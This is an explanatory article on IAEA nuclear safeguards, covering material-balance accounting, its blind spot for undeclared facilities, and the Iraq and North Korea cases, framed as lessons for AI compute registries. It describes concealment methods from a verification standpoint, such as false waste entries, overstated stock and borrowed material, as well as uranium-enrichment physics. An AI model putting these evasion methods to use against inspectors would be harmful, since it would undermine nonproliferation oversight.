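# When the Reporting Government Is the Cheater: Nuclear Safeguards and AI Compute Registries

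## How nuclear safeguards depend on a government's own records

Nuclear safeguards are the audits, measurements and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, uses to check that countries keep their uranium and plutonium out of weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires each member without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, placing all its nuclear material under verification. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have voluntarily offered to accept narrower safeguards. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

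Under nuclear safeguards, each government counts its own nuclear material and reports the figures to the IAEA, whose inspectors check them against what they find in the plants. The government therefore supplies most of the evidence about whether it is cheating. This does no harm in nearly all countries, but Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria each sent in false reports or left out sites. The same problem would arise in any agreement on artificial intelligence that relied on a compute registry (an official record of AI chips, their owners and their locations) if each government kept its own.

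### From the plant to the IAEA

For accounting purposes, a factory that makes reactor fuel consists of one or more material balance areas, zones small enough that staff can measure every transfer in or out and count what is inside. The operator's staff weigh, analyse and log each batch of material, then send the figures to a national authority. That authority and the rules and procedures it enforces make up the state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSAC), which reports to the IAEA.

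The state first sends the IAEA an initial report, an inventory of all the nuclear material in the country that falls under the agreement. This is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and the IAEA bases its own ledger for the country on it. The state then sends inventory change reports, due within 30 days of the end of each month in which material moved. The operator also periodically takes a physical inventory, measuring the material actually present, and the state reports the result within 30 days. Twice a year, the IAEA sends the state a statement of the inventory recorded in its own books for each area.

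Inspectors first make ad hoc inspections to check the state's initial report. In later routine inspections, they compare the state's reports with the operator's records and verify the location, identity, quantity and composition of the material. They can watch staff draw samples and take duplicates for analysis. They can also bring their own instruments and, where the state has agreed, attach seals that show tampering.

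The paperwork limits where inspectors may go, though. During ad hoc inspections, they may go wherever the initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that there is nuclear material. Routine inspections cover only the records and certain "strategic points" that the IAEA and the state have agreed on beforehand. Most plants get a week's notice and the more sensitive ones at least 24 hours, although the IAEA may make some visits unannounced.

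All these terms come from a model agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153 after its document number. Paragraphs 2 and 7 matter most here. Paragraph 2 gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on the state's territory or under its control anywhere. Source material is, roughly, natural or depleted uranium and thorium; special fissionable material is plutonium and enriched uranium. Paragraph 7 requires the state to set up a national accounting system and requires that the IAEA be able to verify the system's findings with "independent measurements and observations."

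Paragraph 31 leans slightly the other way, requiring the IAEA to make "full use" of the state's system and to avoid unnecessarily duplicating its work. Together, the paragraphs describe a relationship like that between a company and its auditor. An IAEA booklet on safeguards uses the same comparison, calling the agency an "objective international auditor". The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) also compares nuclear accounting with financial accounting, but warns that the two differ greatly.

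States with very little nuclear material could sign a small quantities protocol. Those still under the original 1974 version don't have to file even an initial report or admit inspectors, according to the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary. The IAEA's Board of Governors called this a weakness in 2005 and approved a stricter text. Fifteen states still had the old version in 2024, Nuclear Engineering International reported, and the IAEA no longer draws conclusions about such states.

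### The material balance

The central test is a subtraction. For each material balance area and each period:

**MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock**

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be in the area according to the records. The closing stock is the physical inventory, the amount staff measured. All facilities also need entries for waste and accidental loss, and reactors need entries for the plutonium they create and the uranium they consume. A fuel factory needs few of these entries.

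Suppose a factory begins the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 55 kg. The book inventory is 125 kg. Staff measure 124.6 kg at the end of the year, so MUF is 0.4 kg. Scales and chemical analyses have errors and material sticks in pipes, so a plant that handles powders and liquids rarely has a MUF of zero. If the combined measurement uncertainty is about 1 kg, a MUF of 0.4 kg is within the expected error and no cause for alarm.

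Suppose someone removes 8 kg of plutonium. The IAEA calls this amount a "significant quantity", its yardstick for how much material matters for a bomb. The effect on the balance depends on how the thief hides the loss.

| What happened (kg of plutonium) | Opening stock | Receipts | Shipments and waste | Book inventory | Closing stock | MUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 120 | 60 | 55 | 125 | 124.6 | 0.4 |
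| 8 kg removed, no cover-up | 120 | 60 | 55 | 125 | 116.6 | 8.4 |
| 8 kg removed, closing stock overstated | 120 | 60 | 55 | 125 | 124.6 declared, 116.6 real | 0.4 declared, 8.4 real |
| 8 kg removed, false entry for 8 kg of waste | 120 | 60 | 63 | 117 | 116.6 | 0.4 |
| Nothing wrong here, 40 kg in an undeclared plant | 120 | 60 | 55 | 125 | 124.6 | 0.4 |

Overstating the closing stock can hide missing material from the formula, but the independent measurements in paragraph 7 can still reveal it. *Objectives, Diversion of Nuclear Material, and the IAEA Safeguards System* (Buechler, 1983), a training paper by an IAEA official, explains that the agency adjusts the operator's MUF for any difference between the operator's measurements and the agency's. The paper also lists tricks an inspector should expect, such as filling containers with something worthless, presenting the same material for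 counting twice, or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors have gone.

Buechler thought the false waste entry more dangerous than a false stock figure. A false stock figure, which he calls temporary concealment, carries over into the next period, when inspectors get another chance to find it. Fictitious waste, which he calls final concealment, can only be checked at the moment of disposal, because afterward there is nothing left to measure.

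A simpler option is to take the material and let the loss appear as material unaccounted for (MUF), perhaps with inflated error margins and an innocent explanation. This works better at larger plants. At ten times the scale, if the uncertainty grew in proportion to about 10 kg, a missing 8 kg would fall within it.

### A plant outside the equation

The last row of the table involves no trick. Suppose the same government runs an undeclared workshop elsewhere in the country, which holds 40 kg of plutonium from an undeclared reactor. That plutonium was never at the factory, so it is not in the factory's opening stock, receipts, shipments or year-end count. The row is therefore identical to the first one, down to the 0.4 kg.

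With perfect instruments, inspectors would learn the factory's true balance but nothing about the workshop. Adding up the balances of all the country's declared areas wouldn't help either, since none of them includes the workshop. The state would report 124.6 kg of plutonium and possess 164.6 kg. For a factory of this size, the model agreement allows at most 450 inspector-days of routine inspections a year (1.5 man-years, at 300 days each), all of which would take place at the factory.

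Inspectors following the accounts could still find the workshop if its material had some link to declared material or facilities. If the 40 kg had come from the factory, the factory's material balance would have had to account for the loss. Buechler points out that a state that ran undeclared material through an inspected plant, to avoid building another, would also give the IAEA a chance to notice. An unreported import could appear in another country's reports, because INFCIRC/153 requires a state that exports more than a small amount of safeguarded material to tell the IAEA in advance what it is sending and to whom. Those reports are an independent check, meaning evidence from a source the importing state does not control.

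A government that keeps its hidden work entirely separate avoids both risks. It must duplicate reactors and processing plants it may already own, but it can start the parallel chain from its own ore, since paragraph 33 leaves mining and ore processing outside safeguards.

### The insider, the operator and the government

Buechler's paper opens with a list of who might divert nuclear material: "facility operators, individuals or groups of individuals, and States". A national accounting system deals very differently with each of the three. Buechler presented the paper in 1983 at a course in New Mexico for the officials who run these systems. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *International Training Course on Implementation of State Systems of Accounting* (1983) lists people from twenty countries besides the United States, including an attendee from the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission.

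Both the operator and the government want to catch an insider, such as a technician who carries plutonium out of the factory a few grams at a time. Detecting losses and unauthorised removal is one of the purposes of an SSAC, according to the Los Alamos course material, and the state can use the tools described above, which are frequent inventories, careful measurement and someone who asks about the MUF. The IAEA leaves this work to the state. *IAEA and International Safeguards*, a 1977 paper in the archive of the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, notes that the agency has no police powers and no legal authority to deal with terrorists or other non-state adversaries.

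When a factory's operator is cheating, the factory's books can't be trusted, because the managers who keep them are hiding a loss or a sale. A national authority can still catch the cheating by auditing the factory, sending its own inspectors, and comparing what the factory recorded as shipped with what the customer recorded as received. To do this, it must be independent of the company. For this reason, the factors that determine how often the IAEA inspects, listed in paragraph 81 of the model agreement, include whether operators are "functionally independent" of the state's accounting system.

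If the government itself wants the 8 kg, it can order the factory to write the false waste entry and the national authority to accept it, and both sets of records will then agree. An honest official in the authority who notices something must report it to the people who gave the order. The government can hide the workshop even from the authority by leaving it off the list of places the authority supervises, and the authority's staff can go on keeping accurate accounts of everything else. A national system can't catch its own government because each of its checks ends with an official who answers to that government.

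Buechler wrote that IAEA safeguards treat the state itself as the potential diverter, with a "small but finite" probability of attempted diversion. He concluded that the IAEA can't delegate its responsibilities to the state and has to verify the state's information, however thorough the state's own checks are. This is compatible with the "full use" of the national system in paragraph 31 if the IAEA uses the state's records but reaches its own conclusion about whether any material is missing.

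In practice the separation is less clean, because a well-run national system counts in a state's favour. Paragraph 7 requires the IAEA to take account of the system's "technical effectiveness", and the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) still treats that effectiveness as an important factor in planning a country's safeguards. Giving credit for an effective system makes sense as protection against insiders and careless operators, but effectiveness is not evidence about the government's intentions. A state with excellent laboratories and punctual reports is, if anything, better equipped to run a second, undeclared programme.

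### Diversion, correctness and completeness

Under a comprehensive agreement, diversion means removing nuclear material from peaceful activities to make nuclear weapons or other explosive devices, "or for purposes unknown". Because the definition includes unknown purposes, Buechler explains, inspectors don't have to show what became of missing plutonium, and it is not their job to establish who took it. An unexplained shortfall of 8.4 kg is a problem for the state whether a technician or a minister is responsible. Under paragraph 19 of the model agreement, the Board can act when the IAEA is *unable to verify* that no diversion has occurred.

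The hidden workshop is a different offence, at least if its plutonium was never declared, because nothing has left the declared stock. The glossary's term for such plutonium is undeclared nuclear material, meaning material that a state was required to declare and place under safeguards but did not.

An inspector can check a state's declaration for correctness, meaning that what the state declared is true, and for completeness, meaning that it declared everything it was obliged to. According to IAEA training slides, verifying correctness gives assurance that declared material has not been diverted, and verifying completeness gives assurance that there is no undeclared material.

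If the government in the example reports the 124.6 kg that is at the factory but leaves out the workshop, its declaration is correct but incomplete. If it lists both sites but claims 124.6 kg at the factory when 8 kg of that is gone, its declaration is complete but incorrect. The material balance, backed by inspectors' own measurements, is a good test for the false figure at the factory, but it can't find the undeclared workshop.

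The 1983 paper suggests how much practice emphasised correctness. Buechler says that the IAEA should be able to verify that a state has not understated its imports or production. But in describing what inspectors actually establish, he defines "complete" as covering all the nuclear material that has been present *in the material balance area*. By that definition the factory's accounts are complete, regardless of what happens in the workshop.

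The IAEA's current position is broader. Its secretariat told the Board in IAEA (2013) that comprehensive agreements give the agency "both the right and the obligation" to verify that states' declarations are correct and complete. According to its glossary, the scope of such an agreement is not limited to what a state declares. Both statements rely on a reading of the word "all" in paragraph 2 that some states have disputed. The 1972 text gave inspectors much less access than that word suggests. On a routine inspection, they could not visit a suspected workshop that was not on the list. The IAEA would have to seek a special inspection, which required consulting the state and then getting either its agreement or a Board decision that the matter was urgent.

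## Iraq before 1991: an undeclared programme beside inspected buildings

In the years before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors went to Iraq twice a year and checked four places at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre south of Baghdad: a Soviet-supplied research reactor (the IRT-5000), a small French-supplied reactor (Tamuz-2), a laboratory that made reactor fuel, and a store. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) puts these places at little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq was working on a nuclear weapon in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites across the country.

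A former safeguards official recalls in *Experiences in Iraq, South Africa and DPRK*, an interview from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), that Tuwaitha had hundreds of buildings and that every part of the weapons programme began there. The Iraqis kept inspectors under heavy escort, and after an Israeli air raid in 1981 they raised an earth wall at least 30 metres high around the centre. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the war, says in PNNL's *First UNSCR 687 inspection in Iraq* that inspectors didn't know what was happening behind it.

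Routine inspections covered only declared facilities, so Iraq could keep inspectors out of the other buildings without breaking any rule on access. Thorne writes that newspapers speculated about secret work, but the IAEA had no hard information, and foreign governments held what little there was. For example, according to Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, the United States knew that a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim, in western Iraq, also produced uranium, but the IAEA did not know this. Kelley, an American weapons specialist, was later a deputy leader of the IAEA team in Iraq.

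### The hidden programme

In 1981 Israel attacked Tamuz-1, a 40-megawatt French reactor at Tuwaitha that Iraq was about to start up. Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons. Iraq denies this, but it later declared that its scientists had calculated in 1979 that the reactor could produce at most 2 kg of plutonium a year (Albright 1997, *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*).

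After the raid, Iraq failed to buy another reactor and put most of its effort into enriching uranium in secret. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and Iraq wanted to raise that to 93%. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who ran the programme, told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the raid. But his scientists had been studying enrichment since the 1970s, so the raid probably sped up a choice already under discussion.

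| Place | Work | Position when the bombing began in January 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha, uninspected buildings | Experimental magnetic separators, plutonium separation | Separators enriching uranium since 1988 |
| Al Qaim | Yellowcake (uranium concentrate) from phosphate | In production |
| Al Jesira, near Mosul | Conversion of yellowcake into feed for the separators | Industrial-scale plant, new in 1990 |
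| Tarmiya, north of Baghdad | Electromagnetic enrichment | 8 of 90 planned separators in place |
| Sharqat, 200 km north-west of Baghdad | A duplicate of Tarmiya | Buildings 80–90% complete, no separators |
| Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad | Development of gas centrifuges, another enrichment method | Test machines only |
| Al Atheer | Development and production of the weapon itself | Early weapons research under way |

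Iraq needed a great deal of uranium for this. In *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), the Iraqi government's National Monitoring Directorate put the country's whole stock at 539 tons. This included 338 tons of imported yellowcake, 168 tons of home-produced yellowcake, and some imported uranium dioxide and depleted uranium. Thorne gives a smaller figure, nearly 400 tonnes, for the natural uranium that Iraq had never reported to the IAEA. The difference is probably material the agency already knew of. In November 1981 Iraqi officials had shown inspectors a yellowcake store whose contents Iraq and its suppliers had reported, according to *Safeguards and Tamuz*, an article by Gruemm, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department.

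Gruemm added that this yellowcake would come under safeguards only when Iraq purified it. Paragraph 33 of the model agreement exempts mining and ore processing, so producing yellowcake at Al Qaim was not in itself a diversion from safeguards. Iraq was required to declare the material once it refined it at Al Jesira and fed it to the separators, but did not do so.

### Enrichment with magnets

The Tarmiya plant used electromagnetic isotope separation, a method that the United States developed during the Second World War for the Manhattan Project, its atomic bomb programme. Operators turn uranium tetrachloride into a vapour and strip an electron from each uranium atom, which leaves the atom with an electric charge. A high voltage then drives these charged atoms, or ions, into a vacuum chamber between the poles of a very large magnet. The magnetic field bends their path into a circle of radius

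**r = √(2mV/q) / B**

where m is the mass of the ion, q its charge, V the voltage and B the strength of the field. Only the mass differs between the two isotopes. Uranium-238 is about 1.3% heavier than uranium-235, so its circle is about 0.6% wider. At the 1.2-metre radius of Tarmiya's larger machines, the two isotopes would land roughly 15 mm apart after half a turn, and operators could catch them in separate pockets.

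The method is slow because every atom has to cross the chamber in the beam. Albright calculates that one of the larger machines, working as designed, would collect about 2 kg of uranium a month, of which about 14 g would be uranium-235. Iraq therefore planned to use 70 of them to enrich uranium to 18% and 20 smaller machines to enrich it further to 93%.

The United States gave up the process once it had a cheaper one, and published much of the technology. The method's age helped Iraq, although some commentators called the choice obsolete. Iraqi scientists could learn the basics from open literature, and they noted in 1981 that the main equipment was not on export control lists. The machines also had no fast-moving parts, which suited inexperienced engineers. Western intelligence agencies had been following Iraq's purchases of centrifuge technology in Europe, and in 1991 the IAEA's team set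 out to find a centrifuge plant. Iraq had buried the power lines to its Tarmiya plant to hide how much electricity it used.

Iraq declared that the machines at Tuwaitha had produced about 640 g of enriched uranium, at an average of 7.2%. Only 7.3 g of this was above 20%, the threshold for highly enriched uranium. Tarmiya had produced about 685 g at an average of 4%. Together, the two sites' output contained a little over 70 g of uranium-235, about half of one percent of the amount in the 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium that Iraq had set as its first goal.

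These are Iraq's figures, but they agree with monthly progress reports that inspectors seized in Baghdad. In November 1990, Tarmiya's best month, its eight separators ran at about 5% of their design output. Albright concluded that Iraq could not have reached the first 15 kg from natural uranium before mid-1993, and probably would not have done so until a year or two later.

### Four accounts in six months

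Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out early the next year. On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687. Iraq had to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and related facilities, and the IAEA was to inspect them and destroy or remove anything that could be used for a weapon. The agency set up a separate Action Team to do this.

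An IAEA report sent to the Security Council in October 1997 with the UN's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1997) gives the fullest list of what Iraq left out. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) excerpts it in *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. The following sequence draws on the report and Thorne's chronology.

| Date in 1991 | What Iraq declared | What it still left out |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April | No weapons-usable nuclear material | Everything, including the highly enriched reactor fuel on the IAEA's own books |
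| 27 April | Material already under safeguards, 23 buildings at Tuwaitha, the yellowcake plant at Al Qaim | Al Jesira, Tarmiya, Sharqat, Rashdiya, Al Atheer and all the supporting factories |
| 7 July, with additions on 14 and 28 July | Three enrichment methods, plutonium separation, nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium | The purpose of Al Atheer, the real site of the centrifuge work, the plan to use reactor fuel in a bomb |
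| 14 and 21 October | Research on weapons, and Al Atheer's part in it | The fuel plan, and much of the centrifuge and weapon-design work |

Accounts of Iraq's 27 April declaration differ slightly. Thorne calls it Iraq's first admission of material and facilities beyond those the IAEA knew about. The IAEA's 1997 report describes the material as limited to what Iraq had previously declared. Kelley remembers a few paragraphs that covered only activities already under safeguards. Thorne seems to be right about the facilities, at least, since the IAEA had not known about Al Qaim.

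Even on 7 July 1991, Iraq maintained that it had complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and with its safeguards agreement. On 18 July, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iraq in non-compliance with the safeguards agreement.

### How the magnets came to light

Iraq admitted more because inspectors kept finding evidence. The first team arrived in mid-May 1991. Bombs had hit every important building at Tuwaitha, and the Iraqis had stripped out the equipment. In places someone had wrecked the buildings further after the bombing and scattered rubble from elsewhere over the site. The team also went to Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory. They noticed that the site had drawn far more electricity than such a factory would need, through rows of identical distribution cabinets that also made no sense there. They took photographs.

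At the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, the Action Team showed the pictures to a veteran of the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Perricos remembers him sorting them into two piles. The veteran explained that Iraq would enrich uranium to about 5% in one set of halls and to a higher level in the other, a typical Oak Ridge arrangement.

American reconnaissance photographs had meanwhile shown Iraqis digging up large discs outside Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors left. The discs were the magnets for the separators, but analysts could not identify them until a human source helped, according to Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*.

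The second team, which arrived on 22 June, looked for the discs. Guards at a military camp refused to let the team in, and when it got access three days later, the equipment was gone. Three days after that, the inspectors arrived unannounced at another camp. While the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many carrying the equipment in plain view. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. Iraq made its 7 July declaration days later, under threat of tougher sanctions.

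The pattern repeated in the autumn. The sixth inspection team began its mission on 22 September and, acting on intelligence, searched two buildings in central Baghdad, where it found the weapon programme's files. Iraqi officials took most of the papers back for about six hours and later said they had removed those of the weapon-design group. They then held the inspectors in a car park for four days. The team still left with a progress report on the design of an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the core until it detonates, and with proof of Al Atheer's purpose, which Iraq admitted the next month. Tucker calls this habit "cheat and retreat" and observes that Iraq's declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments, because Iraq told the inspectors what they already knew.

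The defection in August 1995 of Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the minister who had overseen the weapons programmes, led to the last large disclosures. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents.

None of this evidence depended on Iraq's accounting, but most of it was available only because Iraq had lost the war. The Security Council had given inspectors the right to go anywhere without notice, seize papers and question anyone, far beyond what a comprehensive safeguards agreement allowed. The United States also steered them by passing on secret intelligence in a form that disguised its source, and Kelley recalls that its heavy-handedness annoyed the Action Team. Even with these advantages, the inspectors did not learn for four years what Iraq had planned to do with its safeguarded fuel.

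### The safeguarded fuel

The first team's most urgent task was to find the highly enriched fuel for the two reactors. The IAEA feared that Iraq had hidden it during the war. At the height of the bombing, Iraq had moved the irradiated fuel to pits on farmland outside Tuwaitha. Iraqi staff readily showed inspectors the pits and helped to measure the contents. Iraq gives the total as 127 kg of uranium at various enrichments. The IAEA's records of this material were accurate, and the agency shipped it out of the country after checking it, finishing in February 1994.

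They might not have stayed right for long. In mid-August 1990, within weeks of invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from that fuel, enrich part of it further and build a bomb in six months. The work was several months behind schedule when the bombing stopped it in January 1991. Albright thinks Iraq would have needed until at least the summer, and perhaps the end of the year, to finish an explosive device, and much longer to make one that fitted a missile.

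The planned six months was also about as long as the interval between two IAEA visits. Gruemm had written in 1981 that once a site held more than 25 kg of fresh highly enriched uranium, its owner could in theory make a bomb quickly, and that the IAEA intended to inspect Tamuz-1 every two weeks if France delivered that much. Israel destroyed the reactor, and France delivered no more fuel. The IAEA continued to visit Tuwaitha twice a year.

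More frequent visits would have raised the odds of catching the diversion, but perhaps not of preventing it. Gruemm thought the main deterrent for a government is the expected punishment, especially Security Council sanctions. By mid-August 1990 Iraq was already under a UN embargo for invading Kuwait, so it had less to lose from an inspector's report.

A 1987 Iraqi study of Tarmiya found that 1.7 tonnes of uranium enriched to 2.5% would cut the time needed to produce the first 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium from about 40 months to 24. Iraq had a similar stock, 1.77 tonnes at 2.6%, which it had bought from Italy and placed under safeguards. The study's author told inspectors that his superiors had given him the figures and that he didn't know where the uranium would come from. Iraq never diverted the Italian stock, but Albright reads the study as strong evidence that Iraq planned to. A government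 can keep accurate accounts of a declared stock while holding it in reserve for an undeclared plant.

One breach took place inside an inspected building. Iraq irradiated nuclear material in the declared IRT-5000 reactor and separated plutonium from it in three campaigns at Tuwaitha's radiochemical laboratory, which was not one of the four inspected places. The IAEA's 1997 report put the yield at about five grams; Thorne says six. Either figure is less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, too little for a weapon but enough to teach Iraqi chemists how to make weapons material. Inspectors found no sign that Iraq had made more than a few grams of weapons-usable material by any route. If the irradiated material came from Iraq's undeclared uranium, the declared accounts would have shown nothing missing.

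Safeguards in Iraq largely succeeded in checking that its declarations were correct but failed to establish that they were complete. The IAEA knew where the declared fuel was, but it missed the undeclared work in a reactor it inspected. Its fuel accounts could not have pointed to Tarmiya, which used no declared material. Because of these failures, the IAEA changed its methods and sought wider powers.

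### Eklund's assurance

On 19 June 1981, twelve days after the Israeli raid, the IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of any breach of the treaty at the Iraqi reactors and that all of Iraq's nuclear material was accounted for (UN Security Council, *2288th Meeting*, 1981). Time reported that month that he also said any secret work there "would be detected with very high probability".

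He may well have been right about the reactors. He told the Council that Iraq could make plutonium in quantity at Tamuz-1 only by surrounding the core with extra uranium, which an inspector would see. Roger Richter, an IAEA inspector who had just resigned, told a US Senate committee that Iraq could have hidden such work during visits and that he believed it wanted a bomb within five years. Time pointed out that Richter had never inspected the reactor and had not explained how Iraq would fool the French technicians there. The raid left this dispute unresolved, but two IAEA inspectors who returned in November 1981 found all 39 French fuel assemblies, matching the records.

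People could take the assurance to cover more than it did. Eklund told the Council that about 98% of the nuclear facilities "of which the Agency was aware" outside the nuclear-weapon states were under safeguards. The IAEA could not calculate a percentage that included plants it did not know about. Gruemm's article at the end of 1981 gave a figure of about 95% without limiting it to known facilities.

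Gruemm also argued that Iraq's other buildings posed no danger because they would come under safeguards when nuclear material first entered them, and because they were useless without plutonium, which only Tamuz-1 could make. In the second half of that year, Iraqi scientists finished the evaluation that recommended electromagnetic enrichment, a route to the bomb that required no plutonium. Applying safeguards to the other buildings also depended on Iraq telling the IAEA when uranium arrived. Uranium later entered the separator hall at Tuwaitha and the plants at Al Jesira and Tarmiya, and Iraq did not report it at any of the three.

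As far as later evidence shows, Eklund's statement was true when he made it. By Iraq's own account, its leaders decided in late 1981, after he spoke, to establish an enrichment programme. But his inspectors' findings were too narrow for the Council to judge whether Iraq had a weapons programme or would later start one.

### Who reported for Iraq

The IAEA's counterpart was the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission. In November 1981 the Commission told the IAEA when the bombed reactor was safe to visit, and it sent someone to the 1983 Los Alamos course. But Tuwaitha was the Commission's own site, and Jaffar worked for the Commission while he ran the enrichment programme. The 1997 paper by Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate lists reports by the Commission's Department 3000 among the technical records of the former nuclear programme. The government moved nearly all the weapons work to Kamel's ministry,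 where Jaffar became deputy minister, only in late 1988.

The same institution therefore answered to the IAEA for the inspected buildings and carried out secret work in the others. It is less clear whether the same people did both. A clerk could have kept the fuel accounts honestly without knowing about the separators, but the Commission's leadership almost certainly knew about a programme on its own site.

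After the war, some people certainly did both. Iraq formed a "Nuclear Team" to deal with the inspectors, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998). In 1991 Jaffar explained the separators to the inspectors and, Albright writes, led them to believe that he had solved many of the problems in running the machines. As a result, they at first overestimated Tarmiya's likely output. Perricos says that another official had been told not to reveal anything, and that his hand gestures gave him away whenever he lied.

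After Kamel's death, Iraq told the IAEA that he had hidden parts of the programme after the war on his own initiative and without the government's knowledge. Iraq also claimed to have abandoned the programme in April 1991, after it had effectively stopped that January. FAS finds this inconsistent with the fact that Iraq hid documents, materials and equipment until at least August 1995.

Iraq had also described a government committee under the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, which it said dated from June 1991. One of the committee's tasks was to "reduce the effect of NPT violation to the minimum". Iraq later said that no such committee had formally existed.

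In its 1997 paper, Iraq also claimed to have declared its nuclear materials and placed them under IAEA control since April 1991, but its declarations that month left out hundreds of tonnes of uranium. Its account of the final inventory was better supported. The IAEA reported in 1998 that it had no indication of any Iraqi nuclear material beyond what it had verified, but warned that no search of a whole country could rule out small hidden items.

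## North Korea, 1992: samples that contradicted the initial declaration

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, which gave it 18 months to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement. *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* (Carlson, 2020) recounts that it took more than six years. The agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and on 4 May the government sent the IAEA its initial report. By July inspectors had laboratory results inconsistent with the report. The first evidence came from samples the IAEA's own inspectors took in a building they had permission to enter, whereas in Iraq the agency had found what it missed only after Iraq lost a war and with the help of foreign intelligence.

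### One campaign, 100 grams

The dispute centred on Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 100 km north of Pyongyang, where a small reactor had been running since 1986. North Korea called it the 5-megawatt reactor, after its electrical output, although it produced roughly 25 megawatts of heat. It ran on natural uranium, with graphite to slow the neutrons and carbon dioxide to cool the core. Britain and France had developed this design in the 1950s to make both electricity and plutonium for weapons. A nearby building, 180 metres long and six storeys high, was what North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Workers there dissolved used reactor fuel and separated out the plutonium, a process called reprocessing.

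Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, led a delegation to North Korea in mid-May. He reported that the laboratory was about 80% complete, with about 40% of its equipment installed, and had no doubt that the IAEA would class the finished building as a reprocessing plant. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), officials said that the laboratory had run only one campaign, in the spring of 1990, using a few fuel rods removed from the reactor because their metal casing had failed. By their account, the rods had held about 130 grams of plutonium, of which the plant recovered about 90 and lost about 40 to waste and equipment. Albright calculates that this corresponds to about 70 rods out of a core of nearly 8,000. The officials said that virtually all the rest of the core was still in the reactor.

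North Korea also admitted to separating a few grams of plutonium in 1975 from fuel used in the IRT, a Soviet-supplied research reactor. The IAEA began to safeguard the reactor only in 1977, under an earlier and narrower agreement.

The declared hundred grams of plutonium was about an eightieth of the IAEA's significant quantity, too little for a bomb. But North Korea had also declared when it separated the plutonium, that it did so in a single campaign, and which batch of fuel it used. Inspectors had not been there in 1990, but they could test these claims because plutonium contains physical traces of when it was purified and how long its fuel spent in a reactor.

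### Swipes that North Korea did not have to allow

Inspectors took samples of the separated plutonium, material caught in the equipment, and several kinds of waste. The operators were willing to help but unprepared, and they had to improvise to reach the most radioactive waste. Officials later told the IAEA that some workers had received excessive doses of radiation in the process.

The inspectors also wiped surfaces in and around the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle purified plutonium through built-in gloves. Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and the United States then analysed the dust. The IAEA had adopted this method, a form of environmental sampling, for its work in Iraq. It could detect a few femtograms of plutonium (a femtogram is a millionth of a billionth of a gram).

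North Korea did not have to permit the swipes. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, former IAEA officials recall that the country agreed readily because it did not know what the swipes could reveal. Demetrius Perricos says the North Koreans found out much later, "with great anguish".

### Dating plutonium with americium

Used reactor fuel contains several isotopes of plutonium. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into a different element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Purifying plutonium removes the americium, so a fresh batch contains almost none. Americium then builds up at a known rate, which lets inspectors estimate when the plutonium was purified.

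If y is the amount of plutonium-241 in a sample and x is the amount of americium-241, the sample must have held x + y of plutonium-241 when someone purified it. Radioactive decay then gives

**y = (x + y)e^(−λt)**, or **t = ln(1 + x/y) / λ**

where t is the time since separation and λ is ln 2 divided by the half-life, about 0.0485 per year. The table works this out for a swipe that a laboratory analyses in mid-1992.

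| Date of separation | Age (years) | Plutonium-241 left, per 1,000 atoms | Americium-241 formed | Ratio x/y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1991 | 1 | 953 | 47 | 0.05 |
| Mid-1990 | 2 | 908 | 92 | 0.10 |
| Mid-1989 | 3 | 865 | 135 | 0.16 |

These figures leave out the decay of americium, which has a half-life of more than 400 years. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in the spring of 1990, the swipes should all have given a ratio slightly above 0.10. The IAEA's measurements instead matched separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Albright's calculation uses a half-life of 13.2 years for plutonium-241, but this changes a two-year age by only about two months, far too little to make one campaign look like three.

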